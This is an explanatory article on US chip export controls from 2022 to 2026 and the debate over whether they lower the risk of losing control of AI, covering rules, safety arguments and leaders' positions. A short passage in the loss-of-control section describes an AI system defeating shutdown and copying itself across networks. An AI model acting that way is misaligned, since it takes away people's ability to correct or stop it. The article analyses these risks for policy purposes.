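# Chip export controls as a way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI

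## Chips, export controls and the fear of losing control of AI

Export controls on AI chips are United States rules that stop companies from selling the most powerful AI processors, and the machines for making them, to China and some other countries without a government licence. The first rules came in October 2022, and the government has revised them several times since, mostly to tighten them but sometimes to loosen them. Its stated reasons were mainly military. From 2023, some heads of AI companies, researchers and policy writers also argued that the rules make humanity less likely to lose control of an AI system if they cause China's AI developers to fall behind. This argument has several versions, and one can be wrong even if another is right.

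### Why advanced AI needs so many chips, and who makes them

A modern AI model is a set of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train it, a developer feeds text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch, for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can be done in parallel, so processors that do thousands of calculations at once are much faster at it than ordinary computer chips.

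Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for AI chips. Its H200 does roughly a thousand trillion calculations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold US regulators once used for the most advanced models, would take a single H200 about 3,000 years. A hundred thousand of them could finish in 12 days at full speed, but real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes many chips. People in the field call this processing power compute.

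Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design theirs in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. The factories depend on machines that few companies can build. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and Tokyo Electron in Japan and a few American firms supply much of the remaining equipment. A country that loses access to any one of these suppliers has to develop a replacement, which takes years.

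Most of these firms are outside the United States, so Washington binds them mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's briefing, describes the effect as "de facto compliance" by other nations. A chipmaker in Taiwan or Korea that ignored the rule would risk losing the American tools its factories depend on.

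### What loss of control means

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It differs from misuse, where an AI system does harm because a person directed it to.

The safety argument for export controls also depends on the premise that losing control of an AI system in one country could harm people everywhere. A system able to defeat its developer's attempts to shut it down could copy itself and act over computer networks in other countries. Anyone who accepts this premise has a reason to care how many organisations worldwide are building such systems, and how carefully.

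### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that handles export licences, wrote the first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October 2022. The rule required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, or a computer containing one, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. It also required licences for chipmaking equipment and for Americans who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips.

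These rules covered all of China, including civilian buyers. The Bureau said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the armed forces, had made it hard to tell which goods would end up in military hands. Some older controls applied only when an exporter knew of a forbidden use, and exporters could too easily be unaware of one.

The 2022 limit covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated quickly but exchanged data slowly enough to stay just within the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the communication test on 17 October 2023 (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which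 is performance per unit of silicon area. The density limit made it harder for buyers to get around the performance limit by combining many small chips.

The same package extended the chip controls to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, and to any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of them. A Chinese firm could no longer buy controlled chips through its branch in Singapore, but it could still rent them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau only asked for public comments on this practice, known as remote access, and did not write a rule until three years later.

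The export controls of 2 December 2024 aimed to limit China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive US goods. New foreign direct product rules extended the controls to some machines made abroad, even if their only American part was a chip.

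Six weeks later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the AI Diffusion Framework of 13 January 2025 extended the controls worldwide. It required a licence for advanced chips sent to any country. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) noted that it also put new controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. Close allies would have been able to buy chips freely, most other countries would have had quotas, and China would have remained barred. Exporters had 120 days before most of the obligations applied, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025).

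The obligations never applied. In May 2025, with the 120 days almost up and industry and partner governments protesting, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No replacement appeared for a year and a half. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

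Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under the 2023 limits. It has limited computing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

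On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau suspended the rule within six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that suspension to 10 January 2027.

The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on memory speed and the other on total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's calculations per second, in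 trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The limit is 21,000, and the H200 comes to about 15,800.

The conditions were strict on paper:

- The exporter had to certify that no American customer would wait longer because of the sale.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American users had received.
- The buyer had to screen remote users of the chips.
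- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment before it left.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so under the testing rule the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on such imports, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

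Records released by a House committee show that the US approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

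By then Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, was partly responsible for the delay. China admitted the first deliveries in August under its own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

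On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter. If the Reuters count is right, most of that stock cannot have been in the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of any processor of this class.

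The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers renting compute. The Bureau filed it on 16 November 2026, days before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and it took effect on the 19th. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, at one site or across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster for frontier training. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

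Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Framework, which the government had stopped defending 18 months earlier. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, and the Bureau played only a small role, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

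### The official reasons

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons for the controls. It argued that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up decisions and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the state was using AI to monitor its citizens. The announcements of 2023 and 2024 repeated these reasons. The rule of November 2026 kept weapons of mass destruction as a reason and added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. When the government loosened the controls in January 2026, it also gave a commercial reason. Kessler said in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

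All of these reasons concern what a government or its agents might do with AI, or who profits from selling chips. The claim that export controls make losing control of AI less likely came mostly from outside government.

Both camps want export controls, though. In October 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the updated rules would "significantly slow" China's work on "next generation frontier" AI, according to Export Compliance Daily. The historian Chris Miller traces even the 2022 controls to a conclusion inside the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes him on this, then argues for looser controls on the mistaken ground that AI progress had plateaued.

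### Three safety arguments and the steps they need

People who defend the controls on safety grounds often run three arguments together.

The fewer-developers argument is that controls lower risk by reducing how many organisations can build the most dangerous systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer (an organisation able to train models at or near the highest capability of its time) has a 5% chance of losing control of a system, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With three, it is about 14%. This reduction depends on the remaining three staying as careful as they were. If the chance for each rises from 5% to a little over 8%, the combined risk is back to about 23%.

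According to the buffer argument, export controls lengthen the lead of the most capable US models over the most capable Chinese ones, and American developers can use part of that time for safety work. One weakness is that American developers also compete with each other. A developer that is nine months ahead of Chinese developers but two months ahead of its nearest American rival has only two months to spare, unless the American companies slow down together or their government makes them.

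The bargaining argument is that a lead in AI, or control over chips, helps Washington reach an agreement with China on dangerous AI and verify compliance. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement. Chips help with verification because large training runs need many of them, only a handful of companies make them, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can inspect software. This argument is in tension with the buffer argument, because whatever Washington gives up in a bargain shortens its lead.

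Between them the arguments need the following steps to hold.

1. Controls cut the compute available to Chinese developers. Smuggling, renting abroad and home-made chips all work against this. The bargaining argument also needs Beijing to mind the shortage enough to pay for relief.
2. Less compute means fewer rivals at the frontier, or later ones. Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips. So can distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copying part of its ability cheaply.
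3. Fewer or later rivals means less racing, that is, less cutting of safety work in order not to be overtaken. The buffer argument collapses without this. The fewer-developers argument can manage with less, provided that the developers who remain do not become more reckless.
4. Somebody uses the time gained for safety. A company can as easily spend a lead on a more capable model.
5. The cost to cooperation is smaller than the gain. Controls may make China less willing to talk about shared dangers, and they give it a strong reason to build a chip industry that no one outside can restrict. For the bargaining argument it is not enough that this cost be small: the controls have to make an agreement more likely than it would have been without them.

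## What the leaders of AI companies have argued

Dario Amodei has made the fullest safety case for chip controls of any AI company head. He runs Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and has argued for controls in testimony, interviews and essays since 2023, though his reasons have changed over that time. Some other company leaders wanted to use chips differently, or doubted that controls work at all. These statements are good evidence of what the leaders claimed and the reasons they gave, but poor evidence that the claims are true, particularly when the speaker competes with the companies that the controls would hold back.

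### Two proposals from 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee that was considering how to regulate AI. In his prepared text, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he made three recommendations. The United States should secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, to keep its lead and to keep the technology away from "bad actors". It should require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. It should also fund research on testing, because the science was at an early stage.

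Amodei tied the first recommendation to the second, writing that securing the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". This is an early version of the buffer argument. He expected the standards to slow AI development, perhaps substantially, and thought the slowdown might be necessary. A country can accept a slowdown more easily if its rivals cannot use the delay to overtake it.

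Loss of control was only a small part of the testimony. Amodei divided the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and put autonomous systems that threaten humanity in the last group. He asked the senators to focus on the medium term, above all on people using AI to make biological weapons, and thought it best to approach the long-term dangers indirectly. He listed tests of whether a system could escape control among several additions that his testing regime "could" include. He did not name China in the text.

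Six weeks later Mustafa Suleyman suggested a different use for chips. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and was then running a start-up called Inflection AI. He told the *Financial Times* that Washington could use Nvidia's processors as a "chokepoint" to impose its rules on everyone else in AI (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’*). He argued that every buyer of Nvidia chips should have to sign at least the voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including his own, had made at the White House that July. Those companies had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to show when content is AI-generated. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), published the same week, reported his broader view that AI needs a "containment" plan.

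Suleyman's plan would decide who can buy chips by their conduct instead of their nationality. On its face, it would let a Chinese company that signed buy chips and bar an American company that refused. The plan does not depend on any country having a lead, and it addresses careless developers directly, wherever they are. Its weakness is that signing means little unless somebody checks whether the signer keeps the promise. Suleyman also put the chance of Congress passing AI legislation as "very low". The US government kept restricting sales by country. Three years after Suleyman's plan, a proposal by Amodei also offered chips in return for good behaviour.

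### January 2025: millions of chips and Chinese power

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek seemed to have come close to the best American models at very little cost, so many people concluded that the export controls had failed or no longer mattered. Amodei replied at the end of the month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

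He began with scaling, the pattern that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold a year. But developers spend the savings on training better models, because more capable models are so valuable to them. Cheaper training therefore does not mean that they need fewer chips.

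He then placed DeepSeek on this curve. V3, the model underlying R1, was close to American models seven to ten months older. A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost of matching a year-old American model to about a quarter. Because V3 was somewhat weaker than those models, by a factor that Amodei generously put at two, its expected cost was about an eighth of theirs. DeepSeek's low cost was therefore roughly in line with the trend, and what was new was that a Chinese company had reached that point first.

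DeepSeek had not been short of chips either. It reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia processors, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American developers had two or three times as many. If he was right, R1 did not show how a Chinese developer would fare if controls cut it off from chips.

Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not have them, the world would be "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies holding such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might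 become a lasting one.

Amodei argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. He said smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but would find it much harder to hide $10 billion. In his example, 50,000 chips cost $1 billion, so a million would cost $20 billion, which supports his point. He did not allow for a change of policy in Washington, such as the decision that December to let China buy the H200.

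Theft is a further problem. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that if such capable systems appeared in 2026 or 2027, China and several other countries could steal the first ones almost immediately. A charitable answer from the same discussion is that the thieves would not have enough chips to run the stolen models on a competitive scale. That is a fair answer to worries about Chinese military dominance, but it helps much less with loss of control, because even a few copies of a dangerous system in careless hands would be a hazard.

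Amodei's essay, however, does not discuss AI systems escaping human control or using a lead to be careful. He wrote that the purpose of the controls was to keep democratic countries at the forefront of AI, and that they were not a way to "duck the competition" with China. A footnote gives the aim as preventing authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance while still letting them share the benefits in science and medicine. The essay mentions AI that builds better AI only as a way to make the American lead permanent. People who worry about loss of control consider the period when AI builds better AI one of the most dangerous stages of development, because each generation of systems would be harder for humans to check.

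### February 2025: two years ahead, six months for safety

About a week later, Amodei explicitly gave the safety reason on the ChinaTalk podcast. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that people concerned with AI safety, including Amodei, had warned against racing for years, and asked how he had come to support export controls.

Amodei answered that he was still worried about a race. If the United States and China were level at every stage, he argued, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, since the economic and military rewards are so large. He also expected American attempts to regulate AI to fail in that case. Opponents of regulation say that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". Each country would have to worry that its rival's systems were unsafe and that the rival would dominate it, and it could not take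 time over its own systems.

A country can gain a lead in AI by speeding up, but that leaves it less time to be careful. Amodei favoured export controls because they widen the lead by slowing the rival instead, though he expected the United States to need some acceleration as well. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe.

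If America has a 24-month lead and uses six months of it, it would still be well ahead, with 18 months left. This calculation depends on several assumptions.

The argument requires a two-year lead, which export controls might produce in future. A week earlier, Amodei had put DeepSeek's model seven to ten months behind. Subtracting six months from that leaves a lead of only one to four months, too little to feel safe to anyone who fears being overtaken.

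The argument also assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, through distillation or published research, a six-month American pause to take more care would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than six months. If they obtained a large batch of chips or stole a model during the pause, the lead would shrink by more.

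Amodei also did not say whether "six months" meant a complete stop or a longer slowdown. If both countries normally move at the same speed, American developers would lose six months of their lead either by not improving their models for half a year or by working at half speed for a full year. The slowdown would give safety researchers twice as long, and newer systems to study.

Amodei also did not say why six months would be enough. The figure was an illustration, and nobody knows how long it takes to make a very capable system reliably safe. A two-year lead would shrink to six months if the work took a year and a half, and no lead that Amodei has considered possible would be long enough if it took five years.

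Finally, American companies have to spend the time on safety even though they compete with each other. Amodei replied that American companies, unlike the United States and China, have a government above them. A single law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so each can be careful without fearing that the others will not be. He said voluntary standards can also help, because if one company behaves much better than the rest, regulators have a reason to act against the others.

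Some of those rivals share at least part of the worry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared with Amodei at Davos in January 2026 and described the world after human-level AI as "uncharted", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. But a shared worry does not stop companies from competing, and Amodei's plan needs a law, passed by legislators who believe that the country has a lead and are willing to give up part of it.

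Amodei said of the plan, "It may be futile, it may not work out." He thought the period that mattered would be 2026 to 2030. Nvidia argues that refusing to sell chips to China only creates customers for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because AI would be transformed long before then.

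He had little faith in the bargaining argument at this point. He described relations between the two countries as "Hobbesian international anarchy", in which no authority can enforce a promise. He thought an agreement might make things 10% safer, which he would welcome, but that only compelling evidence of danger to both countries would get them to slow down together. He told people who want a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence.

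### 2026: the buffer, the two scenarios and the coalition

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* placed the safety argument within a general account of the risks of AI. One chapter deals with systems that act against human wishes. Amodei rejected the view that such behaviour is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds, but he thought the risk was real and hard to remove. He listed four defences, which do not include export controls: better ways of training models, research into their internal workings, monitoring with public disclosure, and laws that apply to every company.

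Amodei presented chip export controls as the first defence against governments that might use AI to seize power. He compared selling the Chinese Communist Party chips with selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that an American company had made the casings. He argued only in the closing pages that denying authoritarian countries chips for a few years would give democracies "a buffer that they can 'spend'" on building powerful AI more carefully. A common legal framework would deal with competition among the democracies' own companies.

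In this version, Amodei promised less than in the interview, only a "slight moderation" in the speed of development. He said that stopping or substantially slowing AI was impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on. In a footnote, he said controls could gain at most "a few years" before China had its own chips. He also admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected both the controls and the regulation in his plan.

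On 14 May 2026 his company, Anthropic, published *2028*, a policy paper that describes two imagined futures. In the first, the US government has tightened the controls, acted against smuggling and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government has left the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China sells cheap AI across much of the world.

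Anthropic argued that a shortage of chips would hold China back, even though Chinese engineers are very good at doing more with less, because researchers need chips to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. It said an advantage in compute therefore becomes an advantage in algorithms, and that this happens faster once AI does much of the research. Anthropic attributed the small gap between Chinese and American models to skilled researchers, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation. It thought the American lead would widen if the United States cut off those chips and stopped the distillation.

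That mechanism is plausible, but it does not determine how long the lead would be. Anthropic put the current lead at "at least several months" and offered no calculation showing how it would grow to 12 or 24. The top of that range happens to match the two years in Amodei's interview. With a 12-month lead, the same six months of care would use up half of it.

In the paper, Anthropic makes the usual argument about racing, that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers publish less about safety and that their models comply more readily with harmful requests. Its concrete examples of danger are cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, repression and military power. Anthropic says a large lead would give democracies "breathing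 room", a phrase Amodei had used before the Senate three years earlier, but here the time is for setting rules and norms for AI. Anthropic does not propose that American developers use a fixed part of it to slow down.

The paper recommended that the US government close loopholes in the chip controls, restrict Chinese access to American models and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures would require an American company to test a model more thoroughly or release it later. The first two might lengthen the American lead, and the third is about market share. The paper did not explain how the lead would reduce the danger from American systems, which Anthropic discussed in other publications.

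In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was "less immediately concerned" about Chinese companies using chips in American data centres, because the owner can cut off a tenant at once, while a company that owns its chips can keep using them to train new models. By May 2026 Anthropic had taken a stricter view of renting compute, listing foreign data centres alongside smuggling as a main way around the controls.

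Anthropic also returned to the bargaining argument, which Amodei had doubted in 2025. It said that it supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that they were most likely to succeed when the United States was far ahead. In the paper's first scenario, the American lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on governing AI. The paper does not explain why Beijing would agree to rules that keep it far behind, or what Washington would offer in return.

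In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he and other safety advocates had concentrated on laws requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, on chip controls and on gathering data about jobs. These had seemed to be all that was possible, he wrote, but "these are not enough." He now wanted an independent body to test every model above a certain compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

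This is the domestic half of the buffer argument, and the first place where Amodei tied it to a detailed legal proposal. Until then, the plan had no legal requirement that companies use their lead to make AI safer. The state laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois mainly require companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents.

For foreign policy, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to outsiders. Members would coordinate their safety rules and admit other countries that met the coalition's standards. He wrote that ideally the whole world would eventually join. Access to chips would depend on conduct, as in Suleyman's 2023 proposal, but the conditions would apply to governments instead of companies. The standards go well beyond safety. Members would have to reject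 AI-powered repression and limit state surveillance, so China's present government would have to give up a method of rule to join. Conditions limited to testing and loss of control would require less of China, but Amodei did not propose them.

### Leaders who doubt the controls

In May 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged senators to avoid rules that could "slow down" the United States in its race with China, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. Amodei had called this objection to regulation correct three months earlier, but he wanted a lead so that the objection would lose its force, whereas Altman used it to argue against the regulation itself.

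Altman did not think that export controls would secure the US lead in AI. He spoke with reporters in San Francisco in August 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*). Asked whether he would find it reassuring if fewer advanced chips reached China, he said "My instinct is that doesn't work" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman worried about China’s AI progress*). He said that a government may control the wrong thing, or that people may build their own chip factories or find other workarounds (The Standard, *Altman warns US may be underestimating China’s AI surge*).

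He also doubted that anyone could say simply which country was ahead. He said China could probably be faster at building capacity to run models, and that research and products were separate matters. If he is right, the lead is not a single number like "24 months" from which six can be subtracted. His objection matters most for competition over customers and military strength, where a country can make up for weaker models by running more of them. Loss of control depends more on the ability of the best models, so it still makes sense to ask how many months apart the two countries' best models are.

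Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has repeatedly called the controls a failure. He says they stifle American economic and technological leadership, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back*, which also cites DeepSeek as evidence that China can build advanced models despite the controls. Nvidia had a great deal to lose from the controls. Gordon reported that China accounted for up to a quarter of its data-centre revenue in 2023.

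Huang and Amodei both warned Washington against a crackdown on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, after a surprise breakthrough by the Chinese start-up Moonshot in 2026, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*. Amodei asked for testing instead of a ban. Chip controls cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, and people in any country can run it. The argument that controls reduce risk by limiting the number of developers therefore depends on whether they can prevent a Chinese developer from training such a model in the first place.

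### Do the controls simply help Anthropic?

The most common suspicion about Amodei's case is that he wants the government to hold back his competitors. One criticism, quoted in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, was that the DeepSeek essay urged "export controls that would help his company". Amodei does have a commercial interest in the controls. He said in the ChinaTalk interview that Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models, and DeepSeek had just released one.

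Amodei has replied that Anthropic supported export controls even when this put it at odds with the US government. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that many people had advised the company to stop, in case officials treated it badly. He then reported that Anthropic's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out. This weakens the first statement, since it suggests that speaking out did the company little harm.

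In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both for a short time, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). This shows that export powers can hurt the company that wants them strengthened. It gives little evidence about Amodei's motives, because he had asked for controls on chips, not for this ban.

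Amodei's proposals for American companies are better evidence of his motives. He told senators in 2023 that safety standards might cause a substantial slowdown, and by June 2026 he was asking for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A company that only wanted protection from Chinese rivals would not need to propose either. A critic can answer that a rich company bears the cost of regulation more easily than a small one. Amodei could reply that the laws he supported in California and New York exempt companies with revenue below $500 million a year.

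The other leaders' positions also count against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI competes with the same Chinese developers, yet Altman doubted the controls that would hurt those developers. Commercial interest predicts Huang's view well, Amodei's fairly well and Altman's badly. This doesn't show that Amodei is right, but it is a reason to check the factual claims in his argument instead of dismissing it because of who he is.

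Anthropic's interests may also distort the debate by reducing the number of expert critics. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, replied to the May paper with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding asked why a thesis he considered weak, from such a valuable company, had drawn so little criticism in two weeks. He wrote that many of the people best able to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to, including several former Biden administration officials who had shaped AI policy. If he is right, the lack of expert criticism is weak evidence that experts agree.

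### Ding's objection to two futures

Ding's larger complaint is that Anthropic offers a false choice: either the United States leads and AI is democratic, or China keeps pace and authoritarian AI prevails. He compared this to the thinking of religious fanatics. He argued that China catching up in AI would not by itself spread repression around the world, just as the internet did not spread democracy the way many Americans had expected. He also doubted that the two countries have separate AI industries. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model made by Moonshot, a Chinese company.

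Ding also disputed Amodei's timeline. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 his company expected it by 2028. Ding joked that it is always two years away. He argued that even after it arrives, countries will take a long time to put it to use, as armies took decades to make full use of electricity. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, the case for the controls looks much weaker, because by then China may be making its own advanced chips.

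A reader who commented on ChinAI found this too dismissive of the chance that AI improves enormously in a short time, for example by doing AI research itself. Ding did consider that possibility, and answered that even a small OpenAI team whose AI wrote all the code had to spend its Fridays cleaning up bad output. But there was already considerable evidence of fast progress. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with access to its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025.

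Slow adoption matters less for safety than for military power. An army has to reorganise before a new technology makes it stronger, and that takes years. The danger of losing control of a system begins when a company builds and starts to run it, even if the economy and the army have not yet adopted it. Ding's long timetable is therefore a good reply to the argument in Amodei's DeepSeek essay but a weak one to the argument in his ChinaTalk interview.

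Anthropic has a fair but partial answer to the charge that it presented a false choice. It called its two scenarios hypothetical and illustrative, and it warned in the same paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. A month later, Amodei described a coalition that the whole world might join. That is in a sense a third future, though it still begins with American and allied dominance.

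The paper leaves out futures that matter more for loss of control than the ones Ding had in mind. In one, the United States is two years ahead, but its companies use the whole lead to build more capable systems, and one of them loses control of its own model. The United States would have everything that Anthropic asked Washington for in May 2026, but the lead would not have prevented the disaster it was meant to prevent. In another, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, but both governments limit the most dangerous work because they have seen evidence that frightens them, a possibility Amodei himself had allowed for in 2025.

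## What researchers, officials and commissioned reports have argued

Within days of the first rule, people outside the AI companies were debating what the chip controls meant for safety. On 14 October 2022, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), asked in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* how the rule would affect existential risk, the risk of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, many of whom worry about AI.

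Clare was unsure when, if ever, China's AI would catch up with America's, and whether the controls would delay this by years or decades. He was also unsure whether cutting trade made war more likely, because each country would have less to lose, or less likely, because it would postpone the dangerous moment when one power overtakes another. He worried that the dispute would damage cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

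Losing control of an AI system came up only in the replies, where Thomas Kwa already gave the fewer-developers argument and its main weakness. He wrote that having fewer players, or making an American developer more likely to get there first, would surely affect whether AI does what people want. But he allowed that American developers might be less careful than Chinese ones, and that the controls might increase conflict. He didn't claim to know how these effects added up.

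A user called aogara guessed that the controls would slow China by a few years but weaken American influence over it. Once China makes its own chips, Washington can no longer use American ones to press it for safety standards. The delay is more likely to outweigh that lost influence if dangerous AI arrives soon than if it arrives late.

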